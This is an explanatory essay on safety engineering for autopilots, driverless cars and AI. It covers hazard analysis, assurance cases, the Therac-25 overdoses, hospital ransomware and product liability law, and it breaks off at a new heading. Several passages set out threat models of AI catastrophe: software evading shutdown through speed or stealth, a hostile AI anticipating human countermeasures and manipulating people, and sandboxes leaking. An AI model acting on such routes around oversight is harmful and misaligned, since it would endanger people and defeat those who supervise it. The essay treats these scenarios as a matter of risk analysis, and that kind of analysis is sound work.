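# Software harm and physical harm, and what safety engineering for autopilots and driverless cars offers AI

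## What safety engineers mean by hazard, failure and assurance

Safety engineers try to keep machines, vehicles and industrial plants from injuring people or damaging their surroundings. For most of the field's history these systems were mechanical, but computers then took over more and more of the control. Jumbo jets of the early 1970s already carried computers that could land them with no visibility, according to a column in Communications of the ACM. Software now moves the control surfaces of airliners and steers driverless taxis.

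Some people hold that AI, being software, is a weaker route to physical harm than a machine, a weapon or a pathogen. This raises the question of whether software-mediated harm (harm whose causal path runs through a program's output, whether a machine, a person or another program acts on that output) differs in kind from harm through physical objects. Others reply that software already flies aircraft and that engineers know how to make such software safe. This raises a separate question of whether the methods that made autopilots safe would also make AI safe. Both questions depend on a few terms that safety engineers use more narrowly than other people do.

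### Loss, hazard, failure and risk

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of finding hazards, starts from losses. A loss involves something of value that people with a stake in the system would find it unacceptable to lose, such as a life, a vehicle, a mission or a confidential file. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. A chemical plant that is releasing toxic gas is in a hazardous state even when the wind carries the gas away from everyone. Engineers try to prevent the release because, unlike the wind, it is something they can control.

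Beginners often confuse hazards with their causes, such as a leaking hydraulic line or a distracted operator. Leveson and Thomas use "hazard" for a state of the whole system, whatever caused it. The distinction matters because an analyst who starts by listing parts that might break will miss the ways the system can reach the same state without anything breaking.

If an airliner's nose drops in cruise when neither the crew nor the flight plan called for a descent, engineers call it an uncommanded pitch-down. This is a hazard because it is a condition of the whole aircraft that could kill everyone on board if it happened close to the ground. It is not tied to any particular broken part. Being in flight also precedes most crashes, but it is not a hazard, because an aircraft must fly to be useful.

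On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 near Tampa pitched down without a command while the autopilot was engaged. The French accident investigators' notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, reports that this lasted about four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. It probably happened during a switchover involving the elevator aileron computer, which helps to move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. The European regulator's later order to airlines, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), lists a malfunction of that computer as a possible contributing factor. According to EASA, in the worst case the elevator could move in a way that overstresses the aircraft's structure. The malfunction was therefore a hazard, even though the aircraft lost altitude only briefly and conditions were favourable.

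*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) locates hazards in the environment, not in the system. Its apparent disagreement with Leveson and Thomas is mostly about where to draw the system's boundary. If the system is the autopilot, the aircraft is part of the environment, and the pitch-down happens there. Leveson and Thomas draw the boundary around whatever the designers have some control over, which for an aircraft maker includes the whole aircraft. With either boundary, a program considered by itself has no hazards. Similarly, the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, and examines software only as part of a particular function in a particular airplane.

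A component fails when it stops doing what its designers specified. A dead reading lamp is a failure but not a hazard. The opposite case, a hazard without a failure, matters more for software. The Mars Polar Lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the landing legs registered contact with the ground. The sensors gave false contact signals while the legs unfolded. This was expected, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, and the program shut the engines down about 40 metres above the surface. Leveson and Thomas ask which component failed. No component clearly did, because the sensors were as noisy as such sensors normally are and the program did what its requirements called for.

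Cases like this undermine a common way of calculating safety. The older methods estimate how likely each part is to fail, combine the estimates into a reliability figure for the whole system, and treat that figure as a measure of safety. This only works if parts fail at random at some average rate, and Leveson and Thomas object that software and people don't behave like that. A program with a wrong requirement goes wrong on every copy of the machine whenever the triggering conditions occur.

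Risk brings in likelihood and severity. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a report for NASA, take over a rough definition from work on machine learning: risk is the expected cost of hazardous outcomes. With $p_i$ for the probability of outcome $i$ and $c_i$ for its cost,

$$R = \sum_i p_i c_i$$

so one chance in a million of killing a hundred people counts the same as one chance in ten thousand of killing one. The same definition of safety also covers epistemic uncertainty, meaning the doubt that comes from not knowing something that one could in principle find out. The distinction is worth keeping. A hazard that nobody has thought of contributes nothing to the calculated $R$, and an impressively small $R$ may only show that the analysts stopped early.

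### Safety and assurance

In engineering, safety means that a system does not cause unacceptable harm to its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with security, which concerns harm that the surroundings do to the system. Safety and security overlap when an intruder takes over a machine and hurts people with it. Bloomfield and Rushby also note that the AI community uses "safety" as an umbrella term for a wide range of harms. A paper on AI safety may be about biased hiring, instructions for making a weapon, or human extinction. An engineer who calls an altitude-hold function safe is making a much smaller claim, about one function in one type of aircraft, and people who compare aviation with AI misunderstand each other when they miss this difference.

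Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system is safe enough. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) limits this confidence to a system "operating within its defined scope", so evidence that an autopilot is safe in one aircraft type does little to show that the same code is safe in another. The framework also extends assurance over the system's whole life. A system can be safe even if nobody has good grounds for believing it is. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want assessors to judge both how safe the system is and how confident they are in that assessment. Assessors who are 95% confident should expect to be wrong one time in twenty, however small the failure rate they estimate.

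Engineers gather the evidence through two kinds of checking that people don't usually distinguish in everyday speech. Verification checks that the system meets its stated requirements. Requirements validation checks that meeting those requirements would remove or reduce the hazards. The Mars lander's program could have passed verification without a fault because the gap was in the requirements, and testing a program against its requirements cannot show that one is missing.

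### The eight steps, applied to an autopilot

Bloomfield and Rushby, who have worked on critical systems for decades and describe themselves as outsiders to AI, summarise the traditional process in eight steps. Their examples come from an autopilot with an altitude-hold mode, which keeps the aircraft at a given height. One hazard they give is an uncommanded pitch-down. The finer design details are only illustrations.

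1. Engineers describe the environment. For altitude hold this covers the airframe and its aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors that measure height (with the ways each can fail and how often), the other computers on board, and the pilots, who are trained. The Tampa incident is a good reason to be thorough about the other computers, since the one under suspicion was not the autopilot.

2. They write the system requirements: what the mode is to achieve in the world, and nothing yet about how. Here the mode must keep the aircraft within a stated band around the altitude that the crew has selected.

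3. Hazard analysis looks for circumstances, in the environment and the requirements taken together, that could lead to harm. An uncommanded pitch-down is one. A slow drift away from the selected altitude is another, because it could bring the aircraft too close to traffic above or below. The nuclear industry adds a useful discipline at this point and fixes in advance the worst external events that the design has to withstand.

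4. Safety requirements turn the hazards into constraints. Leveson and Thomas do this by inverting the hazard: the aircraft must not pitch down without a command. They then add a constraint for the case where prevention has not worked, so that if the aircraft does pitch down, something must detect it and stop it in time. Engineers also set an acceptable rate. For the gravest outcomes the event must be so rare that nobody expects it even once in the combined lives of all aircraft of the type, and no single fault may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

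5. Requirements validation tests whether the constraints cover all the hazards, and it usually sends the engineers back. Suppose they add a device that disconnects the autopilot whenever it orders too steep a descent. The device deals with the pitch-down and creates a new hazard, an aircraft that nobody is flying because the crew did not notice the disconnection. So they add a warning, consider how the warning could fail, and go round again until the list stops changing.

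6. The system specification describes how the mode is to work: which height sensors it reads, how often, and how it converts an error in height into an elevator movement. Hazards turn up here too. An engineer may notice that the design averages two sensors, and that one frozen sensor would then drag the average off. That discovery goes back up to the people responsible for the whole aircraft, who may reopen validation.

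7. Programmers implement the specification, and verification establishes that both the specification and the finished code satisfy the safety requirements. Most of this work is code review, automated analysis of the program text, and testing, for instance by feeding in simulated sensor readings and checking that the elevator commands stay within limits. Verification can also continue in flight, through a guard: a simpler, separately checked component that blocks an unsafe command. The more critical the function, the more independent of the developers the verifiers have to be.

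8. The safety case (Bloomfield and Rushby prefer "assurance case") assembles all of this into one structured argument that the function is safe enough in this aircraft. Its top claim might be that altitude hold will not cause an uncommanded pitch-down more often than the safety requirement allows. Beneath it stand further claims, that the hazard analysis was thorough, that the requirements cover the hazards, that the code meets the specification, each with its evidence. A regulator or other authority uses the case to decide whether the aircraft may enter service.

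Bloomfield and Rushby set a strict standard for that last step. Reviewers attach written doubts, called defeaters, to any point in the argument. A defeater for altitude hold might be that the two height sensors share a power supply, so one fault could disable both. The engineers must refute each doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk, and the case is complete only when nobody can think of new information that would change the verdict. This is an ideal, and other practitioners settle for less, but it is aimed at a real weakness, since the people who assemble a safety case generally want to conclude that the system is safe.

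Of these steps, Bloomfield and Rushby rate hazard analysis, requirements validation and the assurance case as the most important and the most prone to failure. They trace the accidents of modern aircraft to failures in requirements validation, never in verification, which is surprising to anyone who thinks of software safety as finding bugs.

### An autopilot, a driverless car and a language model

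As engineering objects, the three systems differ in who wrote the behaviour, how bounded the task is, and who operates the thing.

A conventional autopilot follows rules that people wrote. Its functions are limited and deterministic, so the same inputs give the same outputs. Alves and colleagues point out that its assurance also relies on handing control to a pilot when something goes wrong. Pilots train for this repeatedly in a simulator.

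*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) places driverless cars at the end of a continuum where conventional engineering still makes up much of the system, although the AI may account for much of the safety risk. The cars use neural networks trained on data to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles. Alves and colleagues observe that developers use machine learning largely because nobody can write the desired behaviour down as explicit logic. A driverless car is designed to drive only on certain roads, in certain weather and at certain speeds, and engineers call these limits the operational design domain. The human in the car may be an ordinary driver with no special training, or a passenger with no controls. But a car can pull over, as the column in Communications of the ACM notes, whereas an aircraft's controls have to work until it lands.

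A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, is near the far end of the continuum. Training produced almost all of its behaviour, and its developer supplies it without fixing its uses in advance. Bloomfield and Rushby say these uses cover basically any task that a person now does at a computer, and some versions, called agents, also take actions through other software. Any member of the public may operate it. Correct behaviour is hard to specify for most of these tasks and hard to check afterwards, and the system can create a hazard by working well, as when it helps someone plan an attack. Of the eight steps, learned behaviour makes specification and verification difficult, and open-ended use makes all the earlier steps difficult too.

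Bloomfield and Rushby observe that as the share of AI in a system grows along this continuum, effort shifts from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", that is, from engineering the surrounding system to trying to make the model itself trustworthy. They consider this shift a mistake, though many AI researchers would disagree. They would rather treat the model as an untrusted component and have something else check what it does. In a car, the checker can be partly conventional software, but they expect that a language model will often need another AI to check it.

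## The argument that software is a weaker route to physical harm

Some people believe AI can do little physical damage, which would make all this checking matter much less. The essay *ASI Is a Risk to Our Digital Way of Life, Not Human Survival* argues this about artificial superintelligence (ASI), a hypothetical AI that outperforms people at nearly every task. Michael O’Connor, a former flight-test engineer for the US Air Force, holds a much milder view. In an op-ed urging AI developers to learn from flight testing, he grants that the comparison is limited because developers can fix software far faster than a flawed physical prototype, and software failures have so far rarely killed anyone. He expects the difference to blur as AI moves into vehicles.

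People often conflate the claim that software has seldom injured anyone with the claim that software acting on its own could not kill people on the scale of a war or a pandemic. Someone can accept that driverless cars will sometimes kill pedestrians and still hold the second claim. People argue for both claims from the same premises, but those premises support one more strongly than the other.

### The premises

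A running program changes only the state of a computer. To hurt somebody, it needs a machine that its output controls or a person who acts on that output, whereas a toxic gas injures whoever breathes it. *Set Sail For Fail?*, Nintil's essay on AI risk, illustrates this argument, though it ultimately takes the opposite side. In its example, a small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, however capable its AI, and would have few options even in seventeenth-century London.

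People also run most physical processes, and they can refuse an absurd instruction or disconnect the system that issued it. The control systems of nuclear power stations generally have no connection to the internet, a precaution called an air gap. As a last resort, the owners of data centres could cut the power. Even an AI with the goal of getting rid of people would depend on them to keep power stations running and replace broken chips.

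Physical things are also scarcer than code and slower to produce. Copying a small program takes a moment, but building and delivering a robot takes metal, motors, a factory and a truck, and clever planning can speed this up only so much. Nintil argues that planning has limits too, since no system can predict a fair coin and much of the social world is noisy enough that more intelligence brings diminishing returns. Large AI models also need a lot of memory. At two bytes for each parameter (the adjustable numbers that training sets), a model with 175 billion parameters takes up 350 gigabytes, so it could not simply hide on millions of household computers. Reviewers of the essay objected that developers can compress models, and Nintil conceded that this might make spreading easier.

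Finally, people can often undo digital damage by restoring a file from a back-up, revoking a password or sending out a corrected version, whereas death and many serious injuries are permanent.

Taken together, these premises describe a chain with several places to break it. If a harmful output has to pass $n$ barriers, and barrier $i$ stops a fraction $b_i$ of whatever reaches it, the share that gets through is

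$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-b_i)$$

If four barriers each stop nine in ten harmful outputs and fail independently, only one harmful output in ten thousand gets through. This is the strongest form of the argument, because no single barrier has to be very good. But if all four rely on the same false sensor reading, they may fail together and let through one harmful output in ten.

### Replies to the premises

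Machines already take commands over networks. *What are the minimum conditions for software global catastrophe?* (Wood, 2023) cites the Stuxnet worm, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the WannaCry malware, which disabled hospital equipment in 2017. Neither program had to build anything, because the victims had already installed the machines. This answers most of the argument that matter is slow and scarce. A program would be slow if it had to build its own robots, but it can send a bad command to an existing pump or car and act about as fast as that machine operates.

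The data centre in the jungle is harmless mainly because it is isolated. Nintil argues that the risk lies in connected societies, where customers can rent computing power fairly anonymously and much of personal life goes through screens. Air gaps still help a good deal there, since attackers know only a few ways to cross them. Stuxnet crossed one on USB drives that careless people carried in.

A person who stands between software and physical harm is a barrier only if they have some reason to doubt the software's output. On a snowy night in December 1972, a Lockheed JetStar crashed near Saranac Lake, New York, and the dispute over its approach chart led to the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1985). The court remarked that few things for sale could have more inherent lethal potential than a navigation aid that omits the highest ground around a landing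 site. Pilots can ignore such a chart, but they have no reason to. The same is true of a nurse who reads a dose off a screen. Nintil assumes that an AI could manipulate people no better than the most skilled human con artist. But con artists already succeed in deceiving people, and an AI could also generate a convincing voice or video of someone the victim knows.

The freedom to copy code, which seemed to set it apart from matter, also lets a single fault spread to many machines. Suppose a company runs 10,000 identical cars, and each has one chance in 10,000 per year of some dangerous failure. With $N$ cars and probability $p$, the company expects $Np = 1$ failure a year, whether or not the failures are linked. If the cars fail independently, the variance is $Np(1-p)$, about 1, and a year with ten failures would almost never occur. If a single fault sets off every car whenever it sets off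 any, the variance is $N^2p(1-p)$, about 10,000. Nearly every year then passes without a failure, but in about one year in 10,000 all the cars fail. If each failure does the same harm, the expected harm $R$ is the same for both fleets, so $R$ doesn't show the difference. A real fleet lies somewhere in between, because a faulty update can reach every car on the same morning, but the cars are on different roads and don't all meet the triggering condition at once.

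When software acts quickly, people have much less chance to refuse or disconnect it. The A320 near Tampa pitched down for only four or five seconds, and nobody on the ground could have done anything in that time. Wood notes that military leaders are arguing for people "on the loop" instead of "in the loop", supervising a weapon without approving each action, because approval takes too long. Nintil's hypothetical AI can do any mental task a person can, a hundred times faster, so a plan that takes a person a forty-hour week would take it 24 minutes. Nintil argues that this speed, with perfect memory and better planning, would be enough to endanger humanity given time, even without exotic technology or rapid self-improvement.

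Nintil's argument generously assumes that safety research has failed and that somebody has given the system an openly hostile goal, because the essay is about what such a system could do and leaves aside how likely it is. The essay also accepts that the system would eventually have to give orders to people and plausibly build robots. Dependence on human labour is therefore an objection only to the scenario in which an AI kills everyone and keeps operating. It doesn't protect against mass injury, which a program can cause even if it stops working afterwards.

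In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the debate about a system escaping control has misled people. Many find that scenario implausible and so dismiss the risk, but he thinks the basic danger comes from the power a superintelligent AI would confer and from lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. If he is right, ranking software below pathogens gets the causal order wrong. A program can help someone make a pathogen, which then supplies the physical means the program lacks.

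### Wood's minimum conditions for a catastrophe

Wood is impatient with dismissals that attack something the worried side doesn't need, such as ever-faster chips or machine consciousness. He therefore lists what he thinks a software catastrophe would need. He says "software" and avoids "AI" on purpose, since nobody denies that software exists and does harm when it has bugs or gaps in its specification. The conditions are that the software

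1. can influence what happens in the world, directly or indirectly, for instance through psychological pressure;
2. has direct or indirect access to physical mechanisms that can seriously harm people;
3. operates in ways that people may fail to understand or anticipate;
4. can anticipate what people might do, and work out and carry out countermeasures;
5. can act quickly or stealthily enough that nobody switches it off or reconfigures it before the catastrophic damage.

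Ordinary control software already has influence and physical access, and it sometimes behaves unexpectedly, but it has no model of the people trying to stop it. Wood calls his conditions minimal, but the requirement for such a model looks unnecessary. Nikos Helios, a reader of Wood's essay, illustrated this with a system that launches fifty plans at once and needs only one or two to succeed. If each plan had an independent 5% chance, the probability of at least one success would be $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%, so the arithmetic of independent barriers can also favour the attacker. An accident, such as the faulty update to every car, needs no countermeasures at all.

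Wood then asks anyone who dismisses the risk to defend at least one of four positions about all such software: that reliable failsafes will constrain it, that people will always fully understand it, that it will never model people well enough to anticipate them, or that it will decide to spare them. The failsafe position is the closest to the argument that software is a weak route to physical harm, but someone who thinks programs lack the physical means for a catastrophe would instead deny the condition about access, which Wood thinks his examples have settled. The examples do show access to centrifuges and hospital equipment. For a global catastrophe, he points to software's involvement with weapons, pathogens and geoengineering, and to infrastructure that may prove fragile in ways nobody yet understands. These make access on that scale possible, but a sceptic can still reasonably ask how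 likely it is.

### Sandboxes, rehearsals and rollbacks

Some researchers who work on AI-controlled robots make a separate claim that seems at first to support the sceptic. They argue that digital actions take place in an environment that people built and can monitor. People can run the program in a sandbox (which isolates it from everything else), rehearse an action without carrying it out, hold it until someone approves, log it, and roll the system back afterwards. They can also test on an exact copy of the environment, because it is itself data.

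Each of these has only an approximate counterpart for physical actions. A simulator never exactly matches the road or the kitchen. A robot's log records the state its software inferred from sensor data, which may be wrong, and a filter that blocks dangerous movements relies on the same inferred state. Nobody can roll back a collision. Even stopping, which is usually the safe choice for a program, can be dangerous for a machine. A drone that shuts down in flight falls, and a robot may freeze while holding a pan of hot oil. On this view, the physical methods give only estimates where the digital ones give guarantees. Showing that safety results from simulation reliably hold on real hardware would remove much of this contrast.

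"Guarantee" seems too strong even for the digital half. The exact copy of the environment contains the files and databases but not the people who will read the output. Sandboxes can also leak in unexpected ways. Nintil describes an attack in which the Pegasus spyware took over a phone through an old image format in a PDF reader, and concludes that new kinds of attack will turn up even in systems that look safely enclosed. A rollback restores records but can't undo the consequences, such as the treatment patients missed before a hospital recovered its database.

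Most of the contrast still holds, and it makes software easier to control than a robot, though not harmless. Somebody has to install the sandbox and the approval step, so they don't protect anyone if the operator leaves them out or the program's author is an attacker. They also stop helping where software-mediated harm begins, which is when the program's output affects the physical world. Engineers can replay a million recorded sensor readings through an altitude-hold program and get the same elevator commands every time, but they need an aerodynamic model to estimate how the aircraft would respond.

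### How the law has drawn the line

Strict product liability applies only to products, so courts and legislatures have had to decide whether to treat software like machines or like books. Under strict liability, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless.

The leading American discussion is in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided under California law. Two enthusiasts picked and ate wild mushrooms in 1988 after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book, and lost. The court held that the ideas and expression in a book are not a product. The plaintiffs had suggested a narrower rule that would apply strict liability only to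 books that give instructions for inherently dangerous activities. The judges thought this distinction unworkable because ideas are so often linked to action, and they feared that liability without fault would deter people from sharing what they know.

The Ninth Circuit had to deal with earlier rulings that treated aeronautical charts as products. One of those cases, *Brocklesby*, arose from a 1973 crash into a mountain near Cold Bay, Alaska, that killed all six crew members. According to *Exploitation of Intellectual Property by Electronic Chartmakers*, the consequence for chartmakers is severe, because correctly reproducing the government's data may no longer be enough if a chart's scale or symbols misled the navigator. The Ninth Circuit distinguished charts from books by comparing a chart to a compass, since both are technical tools, and the mushroom book to a book on how to use a compass.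 The judges added that software that fails to yield the result it was designed for "may be another" such tool. They said this as an aside in a case about a book, so it did not decide how the law treats software.

According to a footnote in the opinion, product liability covers a compass that injures its owner either by exploding or by malfunctioning and leading the owner over a cliff. The law therefore did not require the product itself to strike, burn or poison anyone. The judges also did not doubt that a book could lead to a liver transplant. They were deciding who should bear the cost, and they gave heavy weight to free speech, so their ruling does not imply that information is a weak cause of physical harm.

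European legislators have settled by statute what the American judges left open. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853), software is a product whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The reason, according to the recitals that explain the articles, is that software can cause damage "through its execution". Information that people read rather than run is still not a product, and the examples in the recitals are media files, e-books and bare source code. A digital manufacturing file is a product because it automatically controls a machine such as a lathe or a 3D printer.

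A chatbot is hard to place on either side of that line because it is running software that often delivers information. If it wrongly identifies a mushroom as edible, the injured person will want to call the error a software defect, while the provider will want to call it content. The examples in the recitals don't exactly fit either side's case.

The directive compensates only natural persons, and covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, so a factory owner could not use it to recover the cost of a ruined centrifuge. It also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

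According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the directive entered into force in December 2024 and set a deadline of 9 December 2026 for national laws. It applies to goods that reach the market after that date, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found that only Hungary had adopted its law by June 2026, and Ireland had not published a draft when Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) appeared on 4 December. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a companion law specifically on AI liability (Micallef Grimaud, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026). In Britain, the Law Commission proposed on 8 October 2026 that software and AI should also count as products. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date of the Law Commission's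 final report.

### In kind or in degree

Software-mediated harm differs in kind from other physical harm only if some measure completely separates the two. None of five plausible measures separates them completely, though they do show differences of degree. Some of those differences count against the claim that software is the weaker route.

The sceptic's best measure is the length of the causal path from software to physical harm. When a language model helps somebody plan an attack, the harm still requires materials, skill and a willing person, and each is a chance to stop it. But an autopilot moves an aircraft's elevator through a signal and an actuator, a much shorter path than the one from a laboratory leak to a death on another continent. The path from software to harm can be almost any length, depending on what people have connected the software to.

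Whether harm can be reversed depends on what was damaged and hardly at all on what caused it. A crushed hand is just as permanent an injury whether a program or a worn gear closed the press. The directive also distinguishes by what was damaged. Lost data is not automatically a material loss if the victim can restore it from a back-up at no cost, but the directive makes no such exception for injury. O'Connor's point about quick repairs still partly holds. A manufacturer can often correct every copy of a program within days, which does nothing for the people already hurt but may prevent the next accident.

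The time available to intervene varies greatly for both software and physical hazards. An explosion leaves less time than most programs do, and an epidemic leaves more. Software can act quickly and from a distance, but unlike an explosion it can also work unnoticed for months, so the time to intervene often starts when somebody notices. A central operator may then be able to stop every copy with one command, which nobody can do with a pathogen, though whether stopping is safe depends on what the copies are doing at that moment.

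Copies of a program are more likely to fail together than most manufactured goods are. Physical products have bad batches too, and under the directive a court may find a product defective because it comes from the same production series as one already proven defective. But the brake pads in a bad batch wear out at different times on different cars. Copies of a program don't wear out, and a network can send the input that triggers a failure to all of them at once. Pathogens also multiply by copying, so this difference doesn't separate software from everything physical.

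Software can make the cause of an injury easier or harder to establish. A program that keeps good logs is easier to investigate than a bottle that exploded, but an intruder can make a machine's behaviour look like an accident, and nobody may be able to explain why a neural network acted as it did. Under the directive, if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The court then presumes it unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. The recitals give both machine learning and the link between a medicine and an illness as examples of such complexity, so the rule can help claimants in either kind of case.

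## Tracing how a program's output can injure someone

The path from software to harm can be almost any length, so an engineer has to trace it separately for each system. After an accident, the engineer works backwards from the injury, asking what physically hurt the person, what set that off, and what caused that, until the chain reaches a command a program sent, a number it displayed, or a result it failed to deliver. Before an accident, the engineer follows the same chain forwards from each output. In both cases, the engineer should add protection at the points where something could break the chain.

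Software usually injures people in one of four ways. A program can drive a machine that hurts someone, disable a service that people depend on, misinform a person who then acts on the error, or change what a person believes or intends. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a laboratory for robot safety, define physical AI as AI that acts directly in the physical world, and they exclude systems that act through people. That boundary is sensible for robotics, but an analysis of all the harm software causes should also include cases such as patients who die when a cyberattack shuts down a hospital's computers.

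### Driving a machine

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold in the 1980s. It treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it made by converting the beam. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. Six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators.

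The best-understood overdoses happened in Tyler, Texas. On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays when the prescription called for electrons. She noticed, moved the cursor up, corrected the entry and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The console displayed "beam ready" and she started the treatment. The patient, who died five months later, had been prescribed 180 rads. Simulations done afterwards suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second, concentrated on an area about a centimetre across.

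Two parts of the program ran at the same time, one setting the beam and the other positioning the turntable. Setting the beam's magnets took about eight seconds. The program should have kept checking for corrections during that time, but a coding mistake made it stop checking after the first of several short delays. The part that set the beam therefore kept the X-ray settings, while the part that moved the turntable responded to the change to electrons. Apparently nothing in the software compared the two. Engineers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two events happens first.

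The fault appeared only when someone edited the entry quickly, as practised operators do. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day after the accident and could not reproduce the fault. Three weeks later a second Tyler patient received a fatal overdose in the same way. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could trigger the fault at will. AECL could reproduce it only after he explained how fast to type.

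The Therac-20, an older model, contained the same error but hurt nobody. A physicist at the University of Chicago had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week. The students edited their entries in odd ways, which sometimes triggered the error, but separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. When AECL designed the Therac-25, it decided not to duplicate all of these hardware protections and relied more on software. Comparing the two machines suggests that the missing hardware mattered more than the bug.

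Fixing the bug would not have made the machine safe, because the last overdose, at Yakima, Washington, came from a different error. The program checked the turntable's position only if a certain counter was not zero. Each pass through the routine added one to the counter, which could not exceed 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed a button at just that moment. Nobody has established which software errors, if any, caused the three overdoses that happened outside Tyler and Yakima.

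Leveson and Turner conclude that looking for particular bugs is not the way to make a system safe, since almost any complex program will do something unexpected under some conditions. AECL eventually added a circuit, independent of the software, that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where manufacturers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. Such backups may have the same weakness they are meant to protect against.

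Harmful commands can also be deliberate, like those the Stuxnet worm sent to Iranian centrifuges. A physical limit on what the machine can do helps against both accidents and attacks, as long as the attacker cannot tamper with the limit too.

### Disabling something people depend on

On 3 June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs laboratories for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. They used ransomware, software that locks a victim's computers so that attackers can demand payment to unlock them. The Record's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient’s death, says Britain’s NHS* attributes the attack to a group called Qilin. The laboratories could process far fewer tests, and NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* reports that more than 11,000 appointments were delayed.

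One patient at King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust died unexpectedly during the disruption. According to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*, the trust's investigation found several contributing factors, including "a long wait for a blood test result". This finding does not establish whether a prompt result would have saved the patient.

Counts of the wider harm vary with who counted and when. The regional health board's first figures, in November 2024, included five cases of moderate harm, 114 of low harm and none of severe harm. Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* compares these with NHS data that Bloomberg later obtained, which included two severe cases. A year after the attack, managers confirmed 170 incidents with harm, one severe and 155 low, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Nearly 200 patients harmed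 in major cyber attack*. Delayed care can cause harm long after the delay, so early counts probably tend to be too low.

Hospital records give a better idea of how often such attacks kill. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) matched ransomware attacks on American hospitals with claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mostly covers people over 65. An earlier working paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay describes 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The researchers concentrated on patients already in hospital when an attack began, because a hospital under attack can turn new patients away, which changes the mix of people it treats.

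Patients still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have already gone home, regardless of any ransomware attack. The researchers therefore took the difference in death rates between these two groups at the attacked hospitals and subtracted the same difference at comparison hospitals. The abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026) reprints, reports a 34–38% rise in in-hospital mortality. The appendix by Neprash and colleagues puts the rise at 1.27 to 1.40 percentage points on a base of a little under 4%, or roughly one additional death in hospital for every 75 such patients.

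That is a large effect, though it may overstate the number of lives lost. The working paper found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so perhaps some of these patients would have died within weeks anyway.

When a cyberattack stops a hospital from taking patients, most of them go to neighbouring hospitals. Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths at those hospitals. However, the systematic review *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* cites a finding that, among people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, the share who survived in good neurological condition fell from 40% to 4.5% at facilities near an attacked hospital. The number of patients was probably small, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. The two findings are compatible, because a crowded emergency department could be disastrous for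 the few patients who need help within minutes but barely affect the death rate across all admissions.

These cases also expose a gap in Wood's minimum conditions for a software catastrophe, which include access to physical mechanisms that can seriously harm people. Ransomware in a blood laboratory can harm patients without such access by cutting off a service that keeps them alive.

### Misinforming someone who then acts

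The beam hit the first Tyler patient twice, and the second dose reached him by a different causal path, through the operator's response to the console. After the first dose, the machine stopped and the console displayed "Malfunction 54" and a delivered dose of 6 units out of the 202 the operator had requested. It classed the stop as a pause, which meant a low-priority problem. The machine often paused, and no pause had ever led to anything worse than inconvenience, so she pressed the key to proceed, as she normally did. The second dose hit the patient as he was getting up from the table to find help.

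Here the failure was that the operator lacked accurate information. The hospital's only explanation of Malfunction 54 was "dose input 2", which an AECL technician later testified meant a dose either too high or too low. The display indicated an underdose, probably because the radiation had overwhelmed the chambers that measured it. The operator sat outside the shielded room and could check on the patient only through a video monitor, which was unplugged, and an audio monitor, which was broken.

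It was therefore reasonable for the operator to press the key, as it was for the JetStar's pilots to rely on a chart that left out the highest ground. More training in the normal procedure would not have helped, because she had followed it. AECL later agreed to make dose malfunctions suspend the treatment, and the U.S. Food and Drug Administration insisted on warnings that an operator could understand.

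The intercom worked during the second Tyler patient's treatment, so this time the operator heard a loud noise and his moans, and she ran into the room instead of pressing the key.

### Changing what someone believes or intends
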